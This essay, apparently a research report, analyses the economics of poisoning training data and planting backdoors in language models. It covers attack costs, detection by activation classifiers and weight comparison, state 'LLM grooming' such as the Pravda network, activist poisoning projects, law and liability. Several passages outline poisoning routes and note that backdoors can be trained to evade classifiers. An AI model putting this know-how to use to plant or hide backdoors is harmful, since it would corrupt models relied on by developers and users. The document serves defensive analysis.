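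A monitor can watch the agent's commands or the model's internal activations. In laboratory models, simple classifiers that read activations have been very good at spotting when a backdoor is about to act. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* reports that they scored above 0.99 on a standard measure of accuracy, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A backdoor trained to avoid such a classifier might be harder to detect. *Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models* reports a detection rate of 99.3% at a false-alarm rate of 5%. At that rate, a service that handles a million clean prompts a day would get 50,000 false alarms a day, so an alarm could trigger a second automatic check, but people couldn't review every one.

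Restricting permissions can limit a backdoor's harm without anyone having to find it. The backdoor in Bulut's experiments sent web requests to the wrong address. If the program could contact only approved addresses, those requests would fail whatever the trigger was. Limiting the length of answers would similarly limit the harm from the backdoor that Li and colleagues studied, and costs almost nothing. Strict limits also block legitimate work, so the table includes two hours a week for exceptions. Restricting permissions doesn't help when the harm is in the text itself, such as a biased opinion about a politician.

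Replacing the model is often the simplest choice for a company that downloaded it. Another open-weight model is free, and repeating the fine-tuning may cost only a few dollars. The company mostly pays for testing and for adapting its software. But the new model might also have a backdoor, so it needs the same checks.

Retraining from scratch is by far the most expensive fallback. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, reported that training its V3 model in 2024 took 2.788 million hours on Nvidia H800 chips and cost $5.576 million, not counting earlier research and experiments. Retraining only works if the developer first removes the poison from the data, because training on the same data would plant the backdoor again. If the poison entered during fine-tuning, the developer can go back to the pretrained model and repeat only the later stages, which is far cheaper.

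### Training data or only the weights

Someone who has only downloaded a model's weights can block a trigger phrase they discover or train the model to ignore it, but they can't find out what else the attacker planted. A developer who holds the training data can also search it for the phrase, find the poisoned documents, and see which website, supplier or annotator they came from.

The original version of a fine-tuned model is often public, so a downloader can compare the two sets of weights for a few dollars, provided that the publisher has named the right original. *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026) is therefore too pessimistic about many fine-tuned models when it assumes that downloaders typically can't inspect the training data or make this comparison. Someone who can reach a model only through a chat window can't read its parameters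 and may not see the word probabilities either, so they can only test it with prompts.

The developer's advantage is smaller for poison in pretraining data, because there may be no clean earlier version of the model. If the poison was spread throughout the data, even an early saved copy would have learned from some of it. The developer could instead train smaller models with and without a suspect source and compare them. At the scale of Hu and colleagues' largest model, training each one would cost about $5,400 at $3 a chip-hour, so a pair would cost about $10,800. Testing ten sources separately against one shared baseline would take 11 models and cost about $59,000. These tests could still miss a backdoor that only a larger model would learn.

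## How large the gap is, and whether attackers can be deterred

In every case where both attack and defence can be priced, defending against poisoning can cost more than attacking, though in two of them it can also cost less. Most of the dollar figures in the table are based on illustrative prices for labour, text or computing.

| Point of the supply chain | Attacker's outlay | Defender's outlay | Cost ratio | Confidence |
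|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web data: images on lapsed domains | $60 a year | About $600, once, to publish hashes | 10 | High for the attacker, low for the defender |
| Web data: text in comments | $22,300 | $7,700 to $500,000 to screen 10 trillion tokens | 0.3 to 22 | Low |
| Crowdsourced snapshots | 3,800 timed edits, no reliable price | A new snapshot schedule, no reliable price | Unknown | Low |
| Fine-tuning data | 18 cents to $520, plus the unknown cost of getting the examples accepted | $3,300 to read 10,000 examples | 6 to 18,000 before that unknown cost | Medium for computing, none for access |
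| Uploaded models | $3 to $5 | 9 cents to $5,200 per model checked | 0.02 to 1,700 | Medium for computing, low for what the checks would catch |
| Deployed models | Nothing further | $10,800 to $120,000 per company in the first year | No value | Low |

The $600 in the first row assumes eight hours of a maintainer's time at $75 an hour. The hashes block the attack wherever downloaders check them, so this cheap fix gives the defender the advantage even though it costs 10 times as much as the attack. Nobody has estimated the cost of the harmless images lost. Waiting a day before releasing a Wikipedia snapshot is probably also cheap for the protection it gives. If each timed edit took a minute at $20 an hour, the 3,800 edits would cost about $1,300, but that is a guess.

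The gap looks widest for fine-tuning data, but the ratio of 18,000 is based only on the price of the text. If an attacker also had to spend $3,300 on a bribe or a fake reputation to get the examples accepted, the ratio would fall to about 1.

For uploaded models, the ratio depends on who is checking and what they know. A company that has the model's original spends 9 cents on the check, while one that has to search without it spends $5,200. A hub that could run the 9-cent comparison on all 3.27 million of its public repositories would spend about $295,000. That is at least 59,000 times what one attacker spends, but it would cover every attacker on the site.

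The attacker has already paid for the poisoning by the time a model is in use. If 1,000 companies each spent $12,000 a year monitoring their agents, they would spend $12 million a year in total without raising the attacker's costs.

### Why a cheap attack may not pay

If poisoning is this cheap, we would expect to hear of more victims. Hershkovitz presents four prominent cases, but two were research: the work on lapsed domains and Wikipedia snapshots, and a 2018 experiment with data for setting doses of warfarin, a blood thinner. The other two are Microsoft's Tay chatbot, which Twitter users taught to post racist messages in 2016, and a network of Russian propaganda sites. Raff and colleagues searched for real poisoning attacks by people without full knowledge of the victim's system and found none. They call such attacks unrealistic for most firms, partly because an attacker who has to alter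 a lot of data could use the effort better elsewhere. That argument is weaker if an attacker needs only 250 documents.

Florêncio and Herley addressed a similar puzzle in *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011). Most internet users seemed to get through each year unharmed, even though most people's security has a weak point somewhere and attackers are supposed to find it. They argue that someone who attacks people in large numbers has to make a profit on average, so a few lucrative victims aren't enough. Knowing the name of a customer's dog might open the occasional bank account, but finding out a million dogs' names would cost far more than the information is worth.

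Herley develops the argument in *Security, Cybercrime, and Scale*, where the condition for an attack is

E{G} > C

E{G} is the gain averaged over all attempts, including failures. This is the rule p·G > C + q·F without the penalty term, but C explicitly includes the cost of finding suitable victims and turning access into money.

Finding worthwhile victims can be hard. If one target in 10,000 is worth attacking and the attacker needs one attack in 20 to pay off, the attacker has to find a visible sign that is about 500 times as common among the worthwhile targets as among the rest. Poisoning may avoid this problem, because reaching one more user of a poisoned model costs the attacker nothing and the trigger can limit the attack to particular users. A backdoor triggered by a company's file path, like the one Hu and colleagues planted, would mainly affect people working with that company's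 files.

Attackers can't as easily avoid the problem of making money from the access. Herley, writing when the internet had about two billion users, cites a botnet that sent a third of the world's spam in 2010 and apparently earned its owners only $2.7 million. Criminals were then paying $100 to $180 per thousand infected machines in developed markets, or at most 18 cents each. At 18 cents per machine, a web-poisoning campaign that costs $223,000 per success, as in the illustrative budget, would have to infect about 1.2 million machines to break even. At an assumed $50 per machine, it would need about 4,500. Machines that run AI agents with access to company accounts may be worth much more, but nobody has published a price for them.

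Criminals also have little reason to pay for poisoning pretraining data as long as ordinary malware and prompt injection still work. In *The Work-Averse Cyberattacker Model*, Allodi, Massacci and Williams argue that the large fixed cost of developing an attack makes criminals slow to adopt new ones. Their model predicts that mass attackers will mostly use one weakness per version of a program, choose easy ones, and be slow to use new ones, and data on observed mass attacks supported these predictions. Poisoning pretraining data is the kind of new attack they would be slow to adopt, since skilled labour and a rehearsal make up about nine-tenths of its illustrative $22,300 cost.

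This could change as AI does more of the work. A blog post, *Failure got cheap*, summarises a 2025 paper in which Carlini and colleagues argue that language models will make it worthwhile to attack niche software that previously took too much effort. AI agents could also make poisoning cheaper. If they cut labour costs from $15,000 to $1,500, the campaign would cost $8,800 instead of $22,300. But they would make malware cheaper too, so poisoning wouldn't necessarily become the better choice.

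### Backdoors that nobody has noticed

Known cases may also be rare because victims don't notice attacks. The number of known cases is the number that exist multiplied by the chance of discovering each one, and for learned backdoors that chance could be very small.

Checking a random sample of models would help, but less than one might hope. If a test that catches a share r of backdoors finds none in n models, the true rate could, at the usual 95% confidence level, still be as high as about

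3/(n·r)

For example, if a test that catches 85% of backdoors found none in 1,000 models, the true rate could still be 0.35%, or about 11,500 models on Hugging Face. The value of r is also uncertain for backdoors planted by strangers. No survey of this kind has produced a usable base rate, so developers are still guessing at it.

The lack of known victims is better evidence about some attackers than others. Victims of theft have a reason to investigate, so a wave of thefts through learned backdoors would probably have come to light, although some victims might have blamed an ordinary software fault. Activists usually want publicity, so they would probably have revealed an attack themselves. A government that plants a backdoor for use in a crisis wants nobody to notice it until then, so years without a known incident are almost no evidence of whether a government has planted one.

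### States and the Pravda network

The price of poisoning hardly matters to a state. Novak (2026) reports in *Israel Seeds Internet With Articles From Opaque Group to Influence AI Chatbots* that Israel has spent at least $100 million since 2023 on influencing opinion in the United States, and $1 billion worldwide. Some of that money went on placing pro-Israel material where chatbots might pick it up. Gault (2026) describes in *Israel Is Running a Synthetic Think Tank to Influence AI Search Results* an Israeli-funded think tank that publishes AI-written essays for this purpose. One percent of the $100 million would pay for about 45 campaigns at $22,300 each.

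Leaked documents from the Social Design Agency, a Moscow firm working for the Russian government, show similar ambitions. *Russia's wiki warfare tries to distort reality, documents show* (Baker and Bengani, 2026) describes a plan for Germany that claimed 200,000 web pages and set a target of "training" six AI platforms a month with edited articles. Another plan proposed a copy of Wikipedia for Armenia with false material about a leading politician. European officials believed the documents were genuine, and the reporters confirmed from internet records that 42 of the agency's websites existed. The documents show what the agency hoped to do, but not whether any model learned from its material.

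The best-known Russian effort is the Pravda network. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), which describes a multilingual European model, reports that a French government agency exposed more than 190 of the network's websites in February 2024. The network published over 3.6 million articles that year, apparently more to get into AI training data than to reach human readers. Researchers call this tactic "LLM grooming".

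Whether the Pravda network has managed to influence chatbots is disputed. NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, reported in March 2025 that chatbots repeated the network's false claims in 33% of answers. Alyukov and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, found a much lower rate. They asked four chatbots 13 questions from two countries, four times in each, and 5% of the 416 answers supported a false claim. Pravda sites appeared as sources in 8% of answers, usually with some warning or as one side of a disagreement. The researchers also criticise NewsGuard for not publishing its full list of questions, for choosing obscure ones designed to get past safety filters, and for not separating answers that repeated a claim from answers that flagged it as disinformation.

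They blame "data voids", subjects on which reliable sources have published little. The citations came almost entirely in response to narrow questions about details that mainstream outlets hadn't covered, whereas successful grooming should have shown up across many subjects. This is reasonable evidence that the network hadn't changed the chatbots' answers in general. Someone could still have been manipulating them, because a propagandist can create a data void by inventing a story that no reputable outlet has covered. The test also took place on a single day in April 2025, with models that are now old.

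### Training data and live search

A chatbot can repeat a planted claim because it learned it in training or because it found it through search while answering. Only the training case is data poisoning, but audits of chatbots with search turned on mostly measure claims found through search.

Several audits from 2026 found more Russian influence than Alyukov and colleagues did. GDI's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large on subjects with little or no mainstream coverage. Both repeated contested or false claims from Kremlin-aligned sites in about 70% of their answers. InternetUA's *Дослідження* (2026) reports that the think tank Demos collected about 3,000 answers from five models. About one in six answers supported the claims of a Russian outlet under EU sanctions, while 52% rebutted them. These rates depend heavily on which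 questions the researchers asked, so none of them is the rate an ordinary user would see.

The largest audit suggests that AI assistants cite hostile state sources because search finds them, rather than because someone covertly planted them. Bergmanis-Korāts, Tampere and Fillies (2026), in *LLM grooming, measured*, collected 18,263 answers about the 2026 Latvian election from four assistants. Answers in Russian cited sources that a hostile state owned or influenced 34.6% of the time, compared with 9.8% in English and 4.0% in Latvian. Only 1% of those citations were to the Pravda network, and the rest were mainly to open Russian state media and institutions. The citations did not increase before the election, though one might expect a coordinated campaign to cause an increase. They appeared most often on well-documented subjects, which data voids can't easily explain. The assistants seem to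 have chosen sources partly by language.

There is better evidence that ordinary state media affects training. Waight, Yang and colleagues conclude from six studies that government control of the media already influences what models say, through their training data (*State media control influences large language models*, 2026). *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) matched the FineWeb corpora against a database of state-controlled outlets and found that state media made up as much as 17.8% of the web data in Uyghur. That is 178 times the 0.1% poisoning rate in Hu and colleagues' experiments. Governments publish most of this material for human readers and would pay for it anyway, so its effect on language models costs them nothing extra.

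Since a state can easily afford C and has little to fear from q·F, even a low p may justify the attempt. If a government pays a contractor to publish 200,000 pages, the contractor gains whether or not any model changes. Alyukov and colleagues note that Kremlin campaigns often exaggerate their influence to justify their budgets.

### Activists and artists

Poison Fountain, a project launched in January 2026, aims to damage AI models in general. It relies on website owners to hide links to its faulty code in their pages (Landymore, 2026, *Engineers Deploy "Poison Fountain" That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems*). An anonymous insider claimed that the project's members work for major American AI companies. Its website says that "machine intelligence is a threat to the human species".

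General sabotage depends on the poisoned share of the data, so the project needs a huge amount of poisoned data. To poison 0.1% of a corpus of 10 trillion tokens, it would have to get 10 billion tokens into the final dataset, or a million from each of 10,000 sites. Nobody has published evidence that the project has come close to that amount or made any model worse.

The project costs each volunteer very little, and the volunteers get no money from it. Someone who believes AI threatens humanity may find taking part worthwhile even if p is tiny. Fines would probably deter few volunteers, because an individual site owner is hard to tell from thousands of others. Insiders, if they exist, may be the exception, because they have well-paid jobs to lose.

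Reddit's r/poison group has visibly affected live search. AdNews' *Poison groups are 'lobotomising' AI systems* (2026) reports that the group gained 46,000 followers between January and August. Members posted a story that Donald Trump had died of rabies on 7 June, and the AI summary in the search engine DuckDuckGo repeated it for a while. The summary now appears to be correct. This doesn't show that any model learned the story in training. Reddit took no action because it considers the group "clearly satire". If members mainly want a laugh, G is small, but C is a few minutes of typing and F is zero, so even an occasional success is worth the effort.

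Many artists who use Nightshade, by contrast, want developers to stop using their pictures without permission. This free tool, which researchers at the University of Chicago released in 2024, makes slight changes to pictures so that an image model training on them learns the wrong associations. Using it takes some computing time and may slightly reduce a picture's quality, but artists risk little by altering their own work. A filter that detects and discards the altered pictures gives these artists what they want, and the developer could get the same result by leaving the pictures alone or paying for clean copies.

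### Tracing and punishing an attacker

A penalty only deters people who think they might have to pay it. In the rule, q is the product of three chances: that someone discovers the poison, that investigators trace it to a person, and that a court or government can reach that person. If, for illustration, these were 10%, 20% and 30%, q would be only 0.6%. An attacker who spends $100 and expects $500 in return would then go ahead unless the penalty was more than about $67,000.

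Tracing poison is difficult because a trained model contains no record of which document produced which behavior. Even searching the data for a known trigger may lead only to a comment from a throwaway account. Hershkovitz describes forensic attribution for poisoning as immature and costly. The case of the AI agent that leaked its own credentials should have been much easier to trace, but the person behind it is still unknown.

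A long delay between planting and harm makes attribution even harder, because websites delete their logs, domains change hands and employees move on. But it also makes the attack less attractive to anyone who wants money soon. Suppose the $500 gain and any punishment both come three years after the outlay, and the attacker discounts future money at 30% a year, dividing it by 1.3 for each year of waiting. With q still at 0.6%, the penalty needed to deter the attack falls to about $47,000. If lost records halve q, it rises to about $93,000. A contractor who gets paid on publication is harder to deter, because only the punishment is delayed.

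Sanctions on the Social Design Agency are a rare real-world test of whether punishment deters attackers, and the result isn't encouraging. The United States sanctioned its founder in 2024, and Britain and the EU have also sanctioned the agency. The leaked papers run to April 2026, so the agency evidently kept operating. The sanctions may still have raised its costs, but Baker and Bengani's account gives no budget that would show whether they did.

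### Where computer-misuse law applies

Computer-misuse law mainly covers people who get into systems or alter data without permission. The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act covers unauthorised access, as well as intentionally damaging a computer without authorisation by sending information or code. Its definition of damage includes harm to data integrity. Britain's Computer Misuse Act 1990 covers unauthorised acts meant to impair a program or the reliability of data.

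Both laws plausibly cover an attacker who uses a stolen access token to replace a model on a hub, or who breaks into a company's training data. It is less certain that the US law covers an insider who poisons files at work. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that people don't exceed their authorised access just by using information for a forbidden purpose if they are allowed to see it. Prosecutors might still charge the insider under the part of the law about damage. They could also use that part against someone who uploads a model with a backdoor that runs commands on users' machines, since that closely resembles ordinary malware.

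The cheapest ways to poison web data are harder to prosecute under these laws. Someone who buys a lapsed domain owns it, a website that accepts comments lets strangers write there, and almost anyone may edit Wikipedia. The developer's own crawler then collects the material. A prosecutor could argue that the attacker intended to corrupt the developer's data, and a public statement like Poison Fountain's would help prove intent. But the court would still have to find that publishing a page was an unauthorised act against a computer that later copied it. Courts don't seem to have settled this. The argument is even weaker for propaganda, because publishing a one-sided or even false article is often legal. An artist who alters their own picture is probably the least likely to face prosecution.

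### Denying attackers the gain

Defenders can reduce p without knowing who the attacker is, where they live or whether they have broken a law. The makers of *TildeOpen LLM* filtered Russian state propaganda out of their training data, including the Pravda network and other domains under EU sanctions, and believed they were the first developers to do so. Blocking a few hundred known domains costs almost nothing and could keep most of the Pravda network's 3.6 million articles out of a model. For live search, GDI suggests a regularly updated list of sites to exclude, and Alyukov and colleagues suggest that search companies work with news organisations to fill data voids.

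Blocklists work only on sites that somebody has identified. The leaked plan for Germany didn't name its websites, and Hershkovitz reports that the Pravda network has placed material in several language editions of Wikipedia, which few developers would want to block. Blocking still forces attackers to keep building new sites and reputations, which costs more than adding pages to old ones.

Herley also suggests making an attack less profitable by stopping it from scaling. Some operating systems arrange programs in memory at random, so an attack that works on one machine may fail on the next. AI developers could do something similar by each using different private filters and training settings. An attacker who rehearsed against one developer's process couldn't assume that the same documents would work on another's, and might have to pay for a separate rehearsal for each one.

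Making attacks fail does less to deter people who gain from the attempt itself, such as r/poison's members or a contractor paid by the page. A contractor's client might stop paying if it learned that the pages weren't reaching any models, but the client may know only what the contractor and the press report. An audit that overstates the Pravda network's success could therefore help the network get its next round of funding.

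## Who gains from defence and who pays for it

Fraud at cash machines was an early sign that security depends on who bears the losses as well as on spending. *Why Information Security is Hard* (Anderson, 2001) compares several countries' rules for disputed withdrawals. In the United States, the bank had to prove that the customer was mistaken or lying. In Britain, Norway and the Netherlands, the customer had to prove the bank wrong, which was almost impossible. Banks there became careless and eventually suffered widespread fraud. American banks had much less fraud, although they spent less on security.

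Anderson and Moore, in *The Economics of Information Security* (2006), call this moral hazard, meaning carelessness by people who expect somebody else to pay. British bank staff were careless because they knew that nobody would take customers' complaints seriously. The comparison between countries isn't proof, because their banks may have differed in other ways, but Anderson gives other examples, such as medical payment systems that protected patients' privacy badly when the insurers paying for them wanted the data.

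Security problems are likely when the party that could protect a system isn't the one that suffers when it fails. This is the case in most of the model supply chain. For example, the curator of a free dataset loses no sales when a chatbot trained on it fails.

### Protection that mostly helps other people

In 2000, attackers used hijacked home computers to flood large websites with traffic. Anderson cites the economist Hal Varian, who remarked of these attacks that people might happily pay $100 for software to protect their own machines, but hardly $1 to stop those machines from attacking Amazon or Microsoft. Varian proposed charging the operators of the networks that the traffic came from, because they could supply protection themselves or press their customers to install it. The Council of Economic Advisers' *The Cost of Malicious Cyber Activity to the U.S. Economy* (2018) likewise notes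 that externalities may lead even rational companies to spend too little on security.

Defences spread more easily when those who adopt them benefit. Anderson and Moore observe that two secure internet protocols, SSH and IPsec, were widely adopted because each company could gain from them without waiting for others. Similarly, developers remove duplicate text because it saves them computing. Downloaders have less incentive to check images against published hashes, because they lose thousands of harmless pictures for each poisoned one, while much of the benefit goes to people who later use the model.

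### Buyers who can't tell a safe model from a poisoned one

Customers could correct some of this by paying more for carefully screened models, but only if they could tell which models those were. Anderson illustrates the problem with George Akerlof's example of a town with 100 good used cars worth $3,000 each and 100 bad ones worth $1,000 each, where only the sellers know which are which. Buyers would offer the average, $2,000, but nobody with a good car would sell at that price. Once buyers notice that only bad cars are for sale, the price falls to $1,000.

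A developer that spends $500,000 on screening has the same problem as the seller of a good used car: buyers can't easily tell that the product is better. In Hu and colleagues' experiments, the poisoned and clean versions of the largest model had almost identical benchmark scores, so a customer comparing scores would see no reason to pay more for the clean one. In the economic model in *Cyber Risk and Security Investment*, firms spend too little on security because clients can't observe what they spend. A regulator can correct this by setting a minimum level of spending or by shifting losses from clients to firms.

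Poisoning is worse than the used-car problem in one respect, because the seller of a bad car knows it is bad, while a developer may believe that a poisoned model is clean. A guarantee would therefore show that the developer is confident in the model, or willing to pay for failures, more than that it knows the model is clean.

Independent testing could help, depending on who pays for it. Anderson contrasts the American "Orange Book" scheme, in which the government tested products it intended to use, with the later Common Criteria scheme, in which the seller hires the tester and so has a reason to look for one who will ask few questions. Anderson was involved in about half a dozen disputes over such evaluations and did not find the scheme satisfactory in any of them, though disputed cases are probably worse than average. An AI developer could likewise choose a backdoor test that misses most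 backdoors, and the tester could truthfully report that it found nothing.

### Total effort, the weakest link and the best effort

Even parties that want a secure system may leave the work to each other. Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* distinguishes three cases, in which security can depend on everyone's total effort, on the least effort anyone makes, or on the greatest. Anderson and Moore illustrate them with a medieval city. In a war of attrition, all the citizens' efforts add up. In a siege, the enemy gets in through the stretch of wall that the laziest family has neglected. If champions settle the war by single combat, the outcome depends on the city's strongest knight.

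| Security depends on | Who sets the level if everyone acts alone | Example in the model supply chain |
|---|---|---|
| Total effort | The party with the most to gain per dollar spent | Keeping the overall share of junk in web text low |
| The weakest link | The party with the least to gain per dollar spent | Keeping a 250-document backdoor out of every data source |
| The best effort | The party with the most to gain per dollar spent | Finding and publishing the trigger in a popular model |

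The type of poison determines which case applies to data sources. General sabotage depends on the poisoned share of the data, so every site that removes some poisoned data helps a little. A simple backdoor seems to need a fixed number of poisoned documents, and an attacker can insert them all through one careless source. For example, if a developer uses 100 sources and each has an independent 1% chance of being open to an attacker, there is a 63% chance that at least one is.

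Successive checks are closer to the best-effort case, because an attack fails if any one of them catches it. If data screening, a test of the finished model and a limit on its permissions each miss 30% of attacks, and their misses are unrelated, only 2.7% of attacks get past all three.

In the total-effort case, Varian shows that the party with the most to gain per dollar does all the work and the others free-ride. This produces too little security, because that party ignores the benefits to the others. Someone else might also be able to do the work more cheaply. Adding participants makes a system more reliable when efforts add up and less reliable when it depends on the weakest link. A developer who adds a hundred small websites to a dataset therefore also adds a hundred chances for a backdoor to get in.

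### What a party spends when it counts only its own loss

Gordon and Loeb published a simple way to calculate the best level of security spending in 2002. As *Investing in Cybersecurity* (2016) explains, v is the chance of a breach without extra spending, L is the loss if one happens, and S(z, v) is the chance that remains after spending z. The best z makes this total as small as possible:

S(z, v)·L + z

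This is the rule for D and π(D) from the opening section, with an added formula for how spending reduces the risk. For two broad families of these formulas, Gordon and Loeb proved that the best spending z never exceeds 1/e (about 37%) of the expected loss vL.

The bound assumes that extra spending always reduces the risk, with diminishing returns, but never eliminates it. The mathematicians Lelarge and Baryshnikov separately extended it to every formula for the risk that is log-convex in spending. This means, roughly, that each additional dollar removes no larger a percentage of the remaining risk than the one before. Others have found formulas outside that group for which the bound fails.

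Filtering for poison could be one of the exceptions, because a filter may achieve nothing until it catches enough of the poisoned data to stop the attack. Suppose the expected loss is $100,000, a $60,000 filter would remove the risk, and anything cheaper would do nothing. The developer would then do best to spend 60% of the expected loss.

A smoother case shows how much depends on whose losses count. Suppose that

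S(z, v) = v/(αz + 1)

with v = 0.02 and α = 0.0001 per dollar, so that the first $10,000 halves the risk. These figures are illustrative. The best level of spending is then

z = (√(αvL) − 1)/α

Now suppose that a successful backdoor would cost the developer $5 million and society as a whole $500 million, including the developer's loss.

| Loss counted | Best spending | Remaining chance of a breach | Remaining expected loss to society |
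|---|---|---|---|
| $5 million | $21,600 | 0.63% | $3.16 million |
| $500 million | $306,000 | 0.063% | $316,000 |

A developer that counts only its own loss spends $21,600. Spending about $285,000 more would save society about $2.85 million, but the developer would get only 1% of that saving. Both levels of spending are within the 37% bound, which is $36,800 for the private loss and $3.68 million for the social one. The formula also implies that a party with less than $500,000 at stake should spend nothing, and many volunteers who publish datasets probably have less than that at stake.

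### Developers and the companies that build on their models

The developer in that example acts alone. In practice, developers charge other companies for access to their models, and those companies do their own further safety work. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models one AI provider that serves several competing firms, such as travel agencies whose chatbots sometimes give customers bad legal advice about cancellations. The firms bear the cost of such accidents. The provider chooses how much to invest in safety, then negotiates a fee with each firm, and the firms then decide how much to invest themselves.

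Competing firms generally invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's total profit. A firm with fewer accidents has lower costs and can take sales from its rivals, but much of its gain comes at their expense. The provider may invest too little because it collects only part of what its work saves the firms. Suppose $1 million of safety work would save ten firms $150,000 each, or $1.5 million in total. If the provider could collect only half of the savings through higher fees, it would get back $750,000 and so wouldn't do the work.

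In Tsoy's model, a minimum safety standard for either the provider or the firms never reduces safety, and raises it if it is strict enough to bind. Strict standards cut profits and may lead firms to give up on AI or the provider to leave the market. But a moderate standard for the provider can increase the industry's total profit, because it produces safety work that the firms would together have been willing to pay for.

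Moving existing liability from the firms to the provider changes neither safety nor profits in this model, because the provider raises its fees. This holds only if the fee can adjust. A website owner charges nothing when a crawler copies a page, and somebody who downloads a free model has no contract price to renegotiate. If firms use a free open-weight model instead of the provider's, total safety is generally lower, because they lose the provider's extra work.

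*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models a general-purpose developer and a specialist company that agree how to share revenue. The developer then invests in safety, and the specialist adds to that investment. In this model, a weak safety standard that applies only to the specialist can make the product less safe.

In a simple example from their formulas, with equal costs and an equal split of revenue, the developer and specialist each contribute 0.25 units of safety, for a total of 0.5. A regulator then requires the specialist's finished product to reach 0.38, which it already exceeds. The developer knows that the specialist must meet this requirement even without the developer's help, so it contributes nothing and still collects half of the revenue. Safety falls to 0.38, and the specialist pays for all of it.

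Standards for both parties can avoid this. If the developer must reach a safety level of 0.5 and the finished product must reach 1, safety doubles and each party's profit rises by a third. Without regulation, they couldn't rely on a promise to do the same, because the specialist would profit more by cutting its effort once the developer had invested.

Tsoy attributes the difference between the two results to the earlier model's simpler costs and less detailed treatment of competition and bargaining. The timing of the negotiation probably matters too. A developer that has already fixed its share of the revenue can save money by doing less safety work, whereas one that still has to negotiate its fee would get a lower fee for a less safe model. Companies that sell access to a finished model seem closer to Tsoy's case. Neither paper tests its predictions against real companies, so weak rules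 for specialists are a possible risk that still needs checking.

### When the accident is an attack

Both models describe ordinary accidents, which become rarer as companies invest more. They also assume that one company's safety work adds to another's. An attacker can look for whatever neither company has checked, so security depends on the weakest link rather than on total effort. A regulator would also find it harder to enforce a standard, because an AI model with a hidden backdoor can pass the same tests as a clean one.

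The Gordon–Loeb model has a similar limitation. *A stochastic Gordon-Loeb model for optimal cybersecurity investment under clustered attacks* (2025) describes the original as static, with constant values for the risk and the loss. Ebel and Mitra (2022), in *Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity*, add an attacker who decides how many times to try. Each try costs c and succeeds with chance s, and the attacker gains G if at least one works. The attacker gives up if

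s ≤ 1 − e^(−c/G)

The table applies this to an attacker who would gain an illustrative $500,000 and pays $22,300 for each campaign, as in the earlier budget.

| Chance that one campaign succeeds | Campaigns the attacker runs | Chance that at least one succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4 | 94% |
| 10% | 8 | 57% |
| 5% | 3 | 14% |
| 4% | 0 | 0% |

A defence that cuts the success rate from 50% to 10% makes this attacker try twice as often, so the overall risk falls by only about two-fifths. A further cut to 4% stops the attacks. Ebel and Mitra find that a defender facing such an attacker should generally spend much more than the Gordon–Loeb model recommends, and that the best level of spending can jump as the initial risk changes.

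The calculation assumes that each campaign's chance of success is independent of the others. If a filter catches the first campaign, it may well catch the next seven. It also assumes an attacker who wants money. A government that valued success at $50 million would keep trying until its chance of success per campaign fell below about 0.045%.

Varian also considers a contest between an attacker and a defender, and the result there depends on whose losses the defender counts. In that model, the attacker gives up if

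c/d < v/w

Here c is the cost of one unit of defence, d is the attacker's cost of cancelling it out, v is the defender's loss and w is the attacker's gain. The left side is the marginal cost ratio. Even if this ratio is high, the defender can still make the attacker give up if the loss at stake is large enough compared with the attacker's gain. Suppose the ratio is 100 and the attacker stands to gain $500,000. A developer that counts a $5 million loss has only ten times as much at stake as the attacker, so the attacker keeps going. If the developer counted the $500 million social loss, it would have 1,000 times as much at stake and would spend enough to make the attacker give up.

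One developer's defences may also divert an attacker to another developer with weaker filters, in which case society gains less than the first developer does. Screening a shared corpus avoids this problem among the developers who use it, because it protects them all.

### Which party can prevent the harm most cheaply

In legal economics, responsibility for preventing a harm would fall on the "cheapest cost avoider", the party that can prevent it at the lowest cost. For data poisoning, which party that is depends on what each one can see and how many others benefit when it acts. The costs below come from the earlier estimates, most of which use illustrative prices.

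| Party | What it can see | What a check costs | Who else benefits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset curator | Every document and its source, but not its effect on a model | $600 to publish hashes, $750,000 to screen 15 trillion tokens | Every developer who uses the dataset, and their users |
| Developer | The training data, the training process and the finished model | $7,700 to $500,000 to screen 10 trillion tokens | Everyone who builds on or uses the model |
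| Model hub | Uploaded files and account histories, but rarely the training data | 9 cents per fine-tuned model, if its original is public | Everyone who downloads the model |
| Fine-tuner | Its own examples, and the model before and after | $3,300 to read 10,000 examples | Its customers |
| Deployer | What the model does and which permissions it needs | $10,800 to restrict permissions for the first year | Its own users, but few others |

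The curator is clearly best placed to defend against poisoned images on lapsed domains, because it can publish hashes of the original files. Developers who download the images years later have no originals to compare them with. The fine-tuner is usually best placed to defend against a poisoned set of fine-tuning examples, because nobody else may ever see the whole set.

Hubs are probably the cheapest place to check uploaded models, as long as enough companies would otherwise check for themselves. Suppose a hub compares its 10,000 most popular fine-tuned models with their originals, using the method that flagged 7 of 320 clean models in Bulut's tests. The comparisons would cost $900. If each of the roughly 220 false alarms took four hours to investigate at $75 an hour, the total would be about $66,500. If 1,000 companies instead checked one model each, and each took two hours to set up the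 test, they would spend about $157,000, including the cost of investigating false alarms. On these figures, the hub is cheaper if more than about 425 companies would otherwise run their own checks. Both totals exclude the cost of making clean reference models, which the hub could make once for everybody.

The choice between developers and deployers is harder because it depends on more than cost. In the earlier example, a 2% risk of a $500 million social loss gives an expected loss of $10 million. If a developer spends $500,000 on screening that stops 40% of attacks, the expected loss falls by $4 million. If 1,000 deployers then spend $10,800 each on restricting permissions and stop 90% of the remaining harm, they reduce the expected loss by another $5.4 million, at a total cost of $10.8 million.

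On those numbers, the developer should screen the data, and the deployers shouldn't restrict permissions just to guard against poisoning. But the restrictions also limit the harm from prompt injection and ordinary mistakes, so they may be worthwhile anyway. The 40% is also a guess, and if the filter misses a particular attack completely, the restrictions may be the only remaining defence.

### Duties for more than one party

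Varian notes that the cheapest cost avoider should bear all the liability only in special circumstances. One is the total-effort case, where the avoider should be charged an amount equal to everyone else's losses. The charge gives it a reason to do the right amount of work, and the others can safely do nothing.

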